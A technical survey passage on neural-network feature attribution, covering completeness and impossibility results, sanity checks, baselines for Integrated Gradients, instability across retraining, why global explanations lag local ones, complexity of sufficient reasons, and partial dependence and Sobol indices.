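In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved that completeness generally conflicts with another desirable property, that an attribution reveal the linear model a ReLU network applies around the input. They call this property weak dependence on the input. Within a region where the network is linear, a weakly dependent attribution, such as the gradient, depends only on that region's coefficients and intercept, not on where in the region the input lies.

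Their definition of completeness is looser than the usual one. It requires only a fixed formula that recovers the output from the attribution and the input. In the version with a baseline, the formula uses the input, the baseline and their attributions to recover the difference between the two outputs. Adding up the attributions is one such formula.

The proof counts numbers. With D features, a region's linear model has D coefficients and an intercept, which makes D + 1 numbers. A weakly dependent attribution squeezes them into D numbers, so two different linear models must share an attribution. The formula then has to return the same output for both models, not only at one input but throughout the region, because the attribution is constant there. Two different linear functions cannot agree on a whole region, so no such formula exists. (The squeezing step needs the attribution to vary continuously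 with the coefficients, which the paper does not state. Without that condition, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.)

In the version with a baseline, the conflict disappears if the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region, or if the network has no biases. The minimum has no biases, so its output always equals the dot product of the gradient and the input. The gradient is therefore both weakly dependent and complete in the looser sense.

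Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The coefficients are 3 and 1 at all three points, but the attribution is larger for x2 at the first point, equal for both inputs at the second and larger for x1 at the third. Each result correctly describes the function along the line from the baseline, but part of that line lies in the other region, so none of them can be used in place of the local coefficients.

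Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give scores to the biases too. In any ReLU network,

f(x) = sum over i of x_i × ∂f/∂x_i + sum over k of b_k × ∂f/∂b_k

where the b_k are the biases. Together, the gradient and the bias terms satisfy both properties. The price is a much longer explanation, with an extra number for every bias, and the return of an old difficulty. For the saturated function 1 - ReLU(1 - x) at x = 2, all the credit goes to a bias and none to x, which is the answer that baselines were meant to avoid.

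### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the output varies with feature j near the actual input, while the other features stay fixed. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, g0 and g1, which describe the output for all values within a distance δ of x_j. For example, g0 might rise and g1 might fall. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between them. The theorem has four conditions:

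- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution, which may be a single input.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- Feature j can take every value in some open interval that contains all the values within δ of x_j, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of this interval that lies further than δ from x_j.
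- The class of possible models is rich enough. For both g0 and g1, it includes every function that follows the candidate behaviour when feature j is within δ of x_j and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet the first two conditions, and ReLU networks of moderate size meet the fourth. Under these conditions, every rule for choosing between g0 and g1 satisfies

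specificity ≤ 1 - sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models that follow g0, that the rule correctly chooses g0. Sensitivity is defined the same way for g1. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can achieve a better trade-off between them.

Two functions of one feature are enough to see why:

A(x) = x

B(x) = min(3x, 2 - x)

A and B both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so every complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A and lowers B. The proof generalises this example by showing that, whatever the model does near the input, one can adjust its behaviour further away until the attribution takes any desired value.

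*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) mistakenly describes this theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but Integrated Gradients does. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from such methods.

It is also a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee for all models in the class but leaves open whether attributions are informative about the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore added a result about averages, using models of the form a·xⁿ - x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a certain range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

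They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 test cases per network. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To check these predictions, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the plain gradient sometimes did much better, as did two other methods that examine only the model's behavior near the input. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to chance.

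These results are a reason not to use attributions to advise a rejected applicant on what to change, but they do not make the attributions false. In the example, x = 1 does produce an output 1 higher than x = 0 in both functions, and a reader who claims only that is correct. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model on altered inputs, which can take many runs. In their example, a check for whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output needs about 20,000 runs to detect over 90 percent of sensitive models with no false alarms, even if the output cannot change faster than the input.

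### Randomised weights and labels

Replacing a trained network's weights with random ones should change an explanation of the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers of several image classifiers one after another, starting at the output, and compared the attributions with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled labels and compared the attributions with those from networks trained on the true labels.

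Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, the variant that discards negative signals, gave nearly the same maps after every layer had been randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions remained similar. But the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies an average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, bright objects tend to stand out whatever the weights are. The signed attributions depend on what the network has learned, but the visible shapes may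 come mostly from the photograph.

A shorter paper by members of the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had concluded more broadly that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, who co-developed Integrated Gradients, responded in *A Note about* (2018). Under each map they printed the sum of its attributions, which approximates the difference between the network's scores for the image and for a black image. Maps normalised for display omit this sum. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed the drop in signed correlation for Integrated Gradients and found that DeepLIFT is also sensitive to randomised weights.

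A weakness of the weight randomisation test is that whether a method passes depends partly on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses weight randomisation, but only to complement other tests.

Guided backpropagation also did poorly on a different test. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, used each method to explain an image's correct class and then a random other class, and measured how similar the two maps were, where 1 means identical. Guided backpropagation scored 0.98, compared with 0.61 for Integrated Gradients. Yet its highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object in 84 percent of images. A map can highlight the right object while containing almost no information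 about why the network chose one class over another.

Passing both randomisation tests is also weak evidence that a method can be trusted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for pairs of images that seem identical to people and get the same label from a network, but have very different explanations. They took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. An algorithm refined these changes over 300 steps to alter the explanation as much as possible while keeping the label the same. In one case, the explanation's focus shifted from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

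Even random changes to the pixels changed the explanations a lot. When every pixel went up or down by 8 at random, on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate deliberately.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that this does not show the methods to be wrong. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both images. The two descriptions differ because the network behaves differently at each image, as the minimum does on either side of its diagonal. The experiment is instead a reason not to generalise from one explanation to similar cases. A doctor who learns which part of a scan drove a diagnosis cannot assume that the same part drove the diagnosis for a scan that looks the same.

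### Shifted inputs and the choice of baseline

An attribution can also change when the network's behaviour does not. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network that takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. Each first-layer unit in the original network computes w·x + b, so replacing b with b - w·m exactly cancels the effect of adding m to the input. The two networks therefore have the same weights, gradients and predictions for corresponding images.

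Gradient × input nonetheless gave different explanations for the two networks, as did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the same explanation for both. Kindermans and colleagues then found shifts that made the explanations differ even with the black baseline. Adding a faint checkerboard to every image made a checkerboard appear in the explanation, and a shift calculated from a drawing of a cat made a cat visible in the explanation of a digit.

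An analyst who knows the shift can correct for it by moving the baseline by the same amount, m. Every point on the line from baseline to input then also moves by m, so the gradients, the distances from the baseline and the attributions stay the same. In the first experiment, a zero meant black for one network and white for the other, so the analyst was comparing the digit with two different images. In the checkerboard experiment, the shift turned the old black image into the checkerboard, but the baseline remained a uniform image. The risk is greatest when someone else has prepared the data and the analyst does not know how.

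The baseline therefore helps define the question being asked. For the minimum of x1 and x2 at the input (1, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attribution from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both attributions are correct. The second gives x1 no credit because only x2 changes between (1, 0) and (1, 3). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers explicit baselines an advantage because they make this question clear. It also warns against using a system's average state as the baseline if that state never occurs.

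In medicine, a natural question is which features distinguish a patient's scan from one that would lead to another diagnosis. To answer it, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a counterfactual, an altered version of the scan that the model classifies differently, as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Displaying only the difference between the two images would also highlight accidental changes introduced by the software that generates the counterfactual. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by weighting each difference by its effect on the model's output.

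There is often no obvious choice of baseline, and the results vary a great deal with the one chosen. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* scored explanations of 500 photographs by how quickly the prediction recovered as the highest-ranked pixels were added and how quickly it collapsed as they were removed. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with a baseline of zeros, 0.27 with an average colour, and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

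Averaging over many baselines makes the explanation depend less on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the usual version, Expected Gradients, which draws baselines from a reference distribution, typically the dataset. Kavak and Wachinger tried random noise as the baselines instead, on three image datasets and two types of classifier. They measured the network's average confidence in the correct class while removing pixels in order of importance (lower is better) and while adding them (higher is better).

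| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | Removing pixels | Adding pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| One noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 |

They also tested elaborate methods that use image generators to choose both the baseline and a curved path. Straightening the paths did not consistently make the explanations worse, and using a single noise image as the baseline matched or beat the generators on most measures. This suggests that the choice of baseline, rather than the curved path, explains much of the improvement reported for those methods over a black baseline.

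However, the comparison is not neutral between baselines, because the test replaces removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is probably closer to the average of the noise images than to black. Some of the advantage may come from the test and the explanation representing missing pixels in similar ways. Averaging also changes what is being explained to the difference between the model's output and its average output over noise images. That is a reasonable default when nobody has a particular comparison in mind, but it will not give a doctor a comparison with healthy tissue.

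### Networks retrained from different starting points

Researchers sometimes explain a network to learn about the world, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will grow. This adds another step to the inference, because training starts from random weights and a second run produces a different network. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 networks of the same design on photographs from ten classes, and all reached between 87.4 and 89.1 percent accuracy. For each photograph, the researchers computed the average of the 30 attribution maps and the spread around it, then divided the overall size of the average by the overall size of the spread. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between the networks' maps are larger than what the maps have in common.

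The ratio was 0.59 for the plain gradient, 0.65 for DeepLIFT, 0.70 for Integrated Gradients and 0.39 for SHAP. Only Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a late layer, had a ratio clearly above 1, at 2.36. Differences remained when the networks all started from the same weights, because the random order of training examples also matters. In further experiments, deeper networks had lower ratios, wider ones had higher ratios, and removing nonlinearities raised the ratio sharply.

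A method can have a low ratio and still explain each network well. If two networks rely on different features, accurate explanations should differ, and Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may score low because it is so model-specific. But a single map is poor evidence about the data. Averaging over 30 networks improves the ratio about 5.5-fold, enough to bring every method they tested above 1.

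Caraker and colleagues proved in 2026 that some disagreement is unavoidable when features are correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, equally good models may rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same after retraining must then contradict some of the models, unless it ranks the two features as tied. The researchers checked the proof by computer. They also retrained gradient-boosted decision trees, a common type of model for data in tables, on 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the datasets. Averaging over 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 percent and produced ties between interchangeable features.

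These rankings summarise SHAP values over many cases, so the instability is not limited to explanations of single predictions. Averaging over models is not always appropriate. It can show a scientist what networks trained on the same data have in common, but a bank uses one particular model to reject an applicant, and the average may describe that model badly.

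## Why have tools for describing whole networks lagged behind?

Tools for describing whole models are older than DeepLIFT. In the 1990s, researchers were already turning small neural networks into sets of rules meant to cover every input. Partial dependence plots, which chart a model's average output against one feature, date from 2001. Zhang and colleagues list twelve global methods that explain a trained network with rules, and only four local ones.

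The early methods did not scale. A typical rule is "if x1 and x3 are true and x2 is false, the output is 1". Each yes/no feature can be true, false or absent in a rule, so n features allow 3ⁿ combinations. That is 59,049 for ten features and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a hundred. The KT algorithm, one of the earliest methods, reduced the search to 2ⁿ by using the sign of each weight, since a feature with a positive weight can help turn a unit on only when the feature is true. Another method looked only for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold", which cut the work to roughly the cube of the problem's size. The lag is therefore in deep networks with thousands of inputs, such as pixels, words or letters of DNA.

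### How large is the lag?

Local explanations are modestly more common than global ones in research on text models. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* used a language model to label 2,009 interpretability papers from 2015 to 2024, and a human check of 100 papers found more than 90 percent of the labels correct. In natural language processing, 57.3 percent of the papers used local explanations and 42.7 percent global ones. The local share was 66.5 percent in healthcare but only 25 percent in neuroscience.

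These figures probably understate the gap. The survey's global category includes probing, which tests what information a network's internal signals carry, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies how internal parts affect one another. Both can be valuable, but neither necessarily shows how the network's output depends on its input.

The gap is much wider in studies that test explanations on people. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 such studies, of which 51 used only local explanations, 7 only global ones and 15 both. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 69 studies with local explanations and 4 that used only global ones. These counts measure how much attention each kind of explanation receives, not how good the tools are. According to *Looking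 deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), global interpretability is also so technically difficult to obtain that people "traditionally end up with local" explanations.

### Depth and the number of linear regions

One proposed cause of the lag is that the number of linear regions in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth, and so can the length of an exact region-by-region description.

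*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example of a network with a single input between 0 and 1. Each layer has four units, whose combined output runs between 0 and 1 four times as the layer's input goes from 0 to 1. The second layer repeats this zigzag over each of the first layer's four straight pieces, which makes 16 pieces. After L layers there are 4^L pieces, so ten layers with 40 units in total produce more than a million.

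*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. By its formula, a network with two inputs and five layers of four units can have at least 2,816 regions for some choice of weights, while a network with the same 20 units in one layer can have at most 211.

Trained networks have far fewer linear regions than these maxima. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added a little random noise to the weights and biases of a network built to produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 units, and most of the teeth disappeared. They also proved that, in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. A unit creates a boundary wherever its input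 crosses its threshold, and a typical unit's input does not oscillate enough to cross it many times. In networks trained to classify handwritten digits with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) extended their analysis to more dimensions in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They found about N²/2 regions in a two-dimensional slice through the input space of a network with N units, or some 1,800 for 60 units. Their general bound does not depend on depth, but it rises steeply with the number of inputs. For digit images, which have 784 pixels, a network with random weights and one hidden layer of 192 units divides the input space into 2¹⁹² regions, about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

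Depth is therefore a weak explanation for the lag, and the number of inputs is a better one. But a huge number of regions only rules out describing the network region by region. The zigzag network has a million pieces, yet it can be described briefly as passing the input through the same four-part zigzag ten times in a row.

### Inputs without a fixed meaning

In a table of loan applicants, income means the same thing in every row, but the same pixel position may show a wing in one photograph and sky in the next. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, give this as a reason why global methods that score each input variable do not suit images. A pixel's importance depends less on its location than on the pixels around it. Text and DNA have the same problem. If a motif can appear anywhere in a sequence, average importance may be nearly equal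 across positions even when the network relies entirely on that motif.

An explanation of one prediction avoids this difficulty because the viewer can lay the heatmap over the photograph and see that the important pixels belong to a wing. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) accordingly recommends local methods for unstructured data such as images and text, and global methods for structured data such as tables.

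Describing an image model in general requires concepts that mean the same thing in every image, such as stripes or beaks, and somebody has to supply or discover them. One method that Zhang and colleagues discuss measures how sensitive a "zebra" prediction is to stripes, but it needs example images with and without stripes.

High-dimensional inputs also make the older tools slow. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Permutation importance shuffles each number in turn across the test photographs, so with 1,000 photographs it would take about 150 million runs of the network. The fastest attribution methods score every number in a photograph with one forward and one backward pass. Koenen and Wright argue that attribution methods became popular with deep networks partly because they require only the model and the input to be explained.

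Features in images, text and DNA lack fixed meanings, which is a strong cause of the lag, but it cannot be the only one. Kim and colleagues excluded image studies from their review, and 70 percent of the studies they included still used only local explanations. Sudjianto and colleagues unwrapped a credit network into a list of linear models. Its features also had fixed meanings, but the list was still unreadable.

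### Averages and readable summaries

Any average over inputs depends on the distribution chosen for them. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each determines min(x1, x2) half the time. If x2 ranges from 0 to 2 instead, x1 determines the output three quarters of the time, although the function is the same. This dependence limits what an average can show, but it does little to explain the lag. Analysts of tabular data face the same choice and use averages anyway, and Integrated Gradients, which explains single predictions, also requires a choice, that of a baseline.

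A more serious obstacle is that an accurate description may have to be very long. An attribution for one prediction divides one number among the features, so a single list is enough. But a whole network may use different features for different groups of inputs. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, complained that most global attributions hide these differences by reducing a network's decisions to a single set of features. A separate linear model for every region of the input space is exact but far too long to read.

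Some functions avoid this trade-off. The minimum of 100 numbers has 100 linear regions, but the rule "return the smallest" describes them all. That rule is short because it uses the right concept, and no general method can find such concepts for an arbitrary network, or even establish that they exist. This problem is probably the strongest of the proposed causes, since it applies to tabular data as well as images and faster computers do not remove it.

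### Is the whole model harder to compute with?

A claim about every input, such as "this lending model never uses postcode", seems harder to check than a claim about a single input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, made this comparison precise for classifiers whose features and output are all 0 or 1.

Their central notion is the sufficient reason. A set of features S is a local sufficient reason for an input x if keeping those features at their values in x guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take:

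f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every input z

Here (x_S; z_rest) is the input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. The set S is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every x as well as every z.

With inputs of 0 or 1, min(x1, x2) is 1 only when both inputs are 1. At (0, 1), the set {x1} is a local sufficient reason, because x1 = 0 forces the output to be 0. At (0, 0), {x1} and {x2} each suffice. At (1, 1), neither feature suffices alone, so the only global sufficient reason is {x1, x2}.

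One prediction can have a very large number of smallest sufficient reasons. If 21 people all vote yes and the majority decides, any 11 of them guarantee the result, which gives 352,716 different sets. But a whole model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. If it had two different ones, S and T, changing any features outside S would never change the output, and the same would be true for T. Every feature that S and T do not share lies outside at least one of them, so the shared features would be sufficient on their own, and S and T could not both be minimal.

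Bassan and colleagues also show how to build this set from explanations of single predictions. A contrastive reason for an input is a set of features whose values can be changed to flip the output. A global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input. Otherwise, the output could flip while all the features in the global sufficient reason stayed fixed. A set that overlaps with every set in a list is called a hitting set, and the smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set of all the contrastive reasons.

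The paper's example has three contrastive reasons: {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No feature belongs to all three, so one feature is not enough. Feature 2 belongs to the first two sets and feature 4 to the last two, so {2, 4} covers all three.

These three sets cannot be a real classifier's complete list, which is why {1, 4} and {2, 5} also hit all three even though the minimal global sufficient reason is unique. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips the output, changing them one after the other must flip it at one of the two steps. So {1} or {2} alone is a contrastive reason for some input and belongs on the list. The answer is {2, 4} if the single-feature sets on the full list are {2} and {4}. In general, the minimal global sufficient reason contains exactly the features that can flip the output on their own for at least one input. It lists the features that the model ever uses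 but not how it uses them, so the minimum and the maximum of two numbers have the same minimal global sufficient reason.

To compare the difficulty of such tasks, computer scientists sort them into classes:

- P contains problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains yes/no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
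- coNP contains those where every "no" has such a proof. Two inputs that agree on S but have different outputs prove that S is not a global sufficient reason.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems such as "Is there a set of five features that guarantees this output for all values of the others?" Π₂ᵖ contains the same kind of problem with "is there" and "for all" in the reverse order.
- #P contains counting problems, such as how many inputs produce a certain output.

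A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. They also believe that complete problems for Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are even harder.

The results below are for perceptrons and multilayer ReLU networks. A perceptron is a linear model that outputs 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold. A feature is necessary for an input if every sufficient reason includes it, and redundant if no minimal sufficient reason does. The last row is about computing what share of the possible values of the other features leaves the output unchanged.

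| Task | Perceptron, one input | Perceptron, all inputs | Multilayer network, one input | Multilayer network, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether some set of at most k features is sufficient | P | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Check whether a feature is necessary | P | P | P | coNP-complete |
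| Check whether a feature is redundant | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Count the values that keep the output | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a perceptron, finding a smallest sufficient set is harder for the whole model. With one input, the analyst can rank the features by how far changing each would push the sum towards the other side of the threshold, then fix the top ones until the rest cannot cross it. With all inputs, the problem becomes a puzzle about sums. Suppose the output is 1 when

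3x1 + 5x2 + 9x3 + x4 ≥ 13

Feature x4 makes a difference only if the other terms add up to exactly 12, which happens when x1 and x3 are 1 and x2 is 0. If the threshold were 14, they would have to add up to 13, which is impossible, so x4 would never matter even though its weight is the same. Four features are easy to check by hand, but nobody knows a fast general method for many features with large weights. The coefficients of a linear model describe it completely when the output is the weighted sum itself, but here the output depends only on which side of the threshold the sum is on.

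For multilayer networks, by contrast, finding a smallest sufficient set is harder for one input than for the whole model. For one input, it means searching through exponentially many candidates, and even checking one candidate is coNP-complete. The whole model has only one minimal set, so the analyst can start with all the features and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the others still suffice. This takes one check per feature. Verification software, which either proves that a network has a property for all inputs or finds a counterexample, can carry out these checks on small enough networks. For decision trees, too, the task is harder for one input (NP-complete) than for the whole tree (in P).

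Checking whether a feature is necessary is harder for every prediction than for one. An analyst can check a single prediction by flipping the feature and running the network again, but checking every prediction requires ruling out any input where flipping the feature has no effect.

These results confirm that claims about a whole network are hard to check. For example, checking whether a lending model ever uses postcode is the redundancy task for all inputs. But a strict guarantee about a single prediction can be just as hard to check, or harder, so describing a whole network may not always be the harder computation. Methods such as DeepLIFT explain single predictions quickly because they offer no such guarantee.

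Adding hidden layers to a perceptron leaves the global sufficiency and redundancy tasks in the same complexity class, but depth matters for some other questions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one linear region is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. With one hidden layer, this decision takes polynomial time, but counting the regions exactly is still #P-hard. The count also depends on how a region is defined. They identified six definitions in use, which give between three and seven regions for one small network with two inputs.

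These are all worst-case results. They show that no fast algorithm works for every network, if the usual beliefs about the complexity classes are correct, but they don't show that the networks people train are among the difficult ones. Many of the results in the 2024 paper carry over to continuous features. However, its definitions treat every combination of values equally, including impossible ones, so a single impossible applicant is enough to put a feature in the global sufficient reason.

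### Shapley values and weaker guarantees

For Shapley values, the global task is at least as hard as the local one. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, define a feature's global value as the average of its local values over a distribution of inputs. That distribution can be a dataset with a single input, in which case the global value equals the local value. So, at least when absent features take fixed baseline values, a fast method for the global task would also solve the local one.

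Both tasks take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles of regression trees, whether the absent features take fixed baseline values or random values drawn independently of the known features. If the random values must be consistent with the known features, as in the original SHAP, the local task becomes NP-hard even for a decision tree when the distribution comes from a dataset.

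For the two types of neural network studied, recurrent ReLU networks and networks with sigmoid units, both tasks are hard even with a fixed baseline. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a given voter in a weighted vote can never change the result, much like the question about x4 above. This problem is coNP-complete. A voter's Shapley value is 0 if they can never change the result and positive otherwise, so a fast way to compute the exact value would also solve the voting problem. Practical software avoids this difficulty by approximating the value.

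In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) found a case where the global task is easier even for neural networks. Strict global sufficient reasons often include nearly every feature, so they explain little. Their alternative requires only that the output stay the same with at least some chosen probability δ when the other features vary at random. The global version averages this probability over all inputs.

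The minimum of two random bits shows why averaging helps. At (1, 0) the output is 0, and a random input also gives 0 with probability 0.75. Fixing x1 at 1 lowers that probability to 0.5, and fixing both bits raises it to 1. So for a single prediction, knowing more bits can make the output less certain. But the probability of getting the same output, averaged over all four inputs, rises from 0.625 with nothing fixed to 0.75 with one bit fixed and 1 with both.

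The average never falls when a feature is added, so the analyst can remove features one by one while the average stays above δ. Once no single feature can be removed, no smaller subset of the remaining features would keep the average above δ either. With a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, whereas the version for a single prediction is NP-hard.

The result then describes the dataset as much as the model. If every applicant has a different exact income, income alone identifies the applicant and therefore the prediction. Income would count as a sufficient reason with probability 1 even if the model ignored it. Grouping incomes into bands would reduce the problem, but the result would then depend on the choice of bands.

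### Who asks for explanations

Demand also favours explanations of single predictions, though not in every field. Patients and therapists mostly ask about individual decisions, which is consistent with the high share of local explanations in healthcare. Global explanations dominate in neuroscience, where 64 percent of the papers that *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* covers use probing, often to compare a model's internal signals with brain activity.

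The law creates demand for explanations of both single decisions and whole models. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from significant decisions made by automated systems alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that it includes a right to contest such a decision, which calls for an explanation of that decision. Kim and colleagues note that the regulation also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could well mean a description of the whole system. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and an explanation of one rejected application can rarely show whether a model discriminates in general.

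Researchers also prefer local methods because they are convenient. The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* attributes the popularity of SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one input) outside natural language processing largely to familiar, well-documented software. Explanations in ordinary language are newer and often require even less skill, because researchers can just ask the model to explain its own answer. In 2023 and 2024, nearly half of the papers from other fields that used large language models relied on such explanations. The survey classes these as local too, and researchers still dispute whether they reflect how the model reached its answer.

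## How can a network's average dependence on each input be measured?

Dataset-level explanations measure how a network's output or error changes, on average over many inputs, when one feature changes or is missing. Some give a curve for each feature, and others a single number. They only require running the network, so they work for any kind of model.

### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot is a curve. To find its height at a value x of feature j, the analyst sets feature j to x in every case of the dataset, leaves the other features as they are, runs the network on all the altered cases and averages the outputs:

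PD_j(x) = (1/N) × sum over i of f(x, other features of case i)

For min(x1, x2), suppose x1 is fixed and x2 varies uniformly between 0 and 1. With probability x1, x2 is the smaller input, and the output is then x1/2 on average. Otherwise the output is x1. The overall average is x1 · x1/2 + (1 - x1) · x1, which simplifies to x1 - x1²/2.

This curve is steep at first and flat by the time x1 reaches 1. Its slope, 1 - x1, is the probability that x2 is larger, which is when x1 determines the output. For the maximum of the two inputs, the curve is (1 + x1²)/2, which starts flat and gets steeper, so an analyst can tell the two functions apart. But the following function has exactly the same two plots as the minimum:

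g(x1, x2) = (x1 - x1²/2) + (x2 - x2²/2) - 1/3

At (1, 1), g is 2/3 and the minimum is 1. At (0, 1), g is 1/6 and the minimum is 0. The plots don't show which of the two functions the network computes.

Drawing a separate curve for each case recovers some of the information lost by averaging. Hooker and Mentch (2019) describe these individual conditional expectation plots in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. When the output is the minimum of x1 and x2, each curve rises with slope 1 until x1 reaches that case's value of x2, then stays flat. Someone who saw several of these curves could probably guess the rule, but this would be much harder with a hundred features, because the point where a curve flattens could depend on the other 99.

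Averaging can hide a dependence completely. If the function is x1 · x2 and the two features are independent and each average 0, both partial dependence plots are flat lines at 0.

### Dividing up the variance

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) measures how much of a function the single-feature curves miss. It splits the function into a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on. With two features,

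f(x1, x2) = f_0 + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2)

Here f_0 is the average output, f_1 is the partial dependence curve of x1 minus f_0, and f_12 is the remaining interaction. When the features are independent, the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add to the variance of the output. Dividing each part's variance by this total gives its Sobol index.

The minimum has an average of 1/3 and a variance of 1/18. The functions f_1 and f_2 each have a variance of 1/45, or 40 percent of the total, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 20 percent. The interaction is positive when the two inputs are close together (1/3 at (1, 1)) and negative when they are far apart (-1/6 at (0, 1)). The function g is f_0 + f_1 + f_2, so a sum of single-feature functions cannot reproduce that 20 percent of the variance.

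The total index of x1 is the sum of all parts that involve x1, which is 60 percent. The two total indices add up to 120 percent because both include the interaction.

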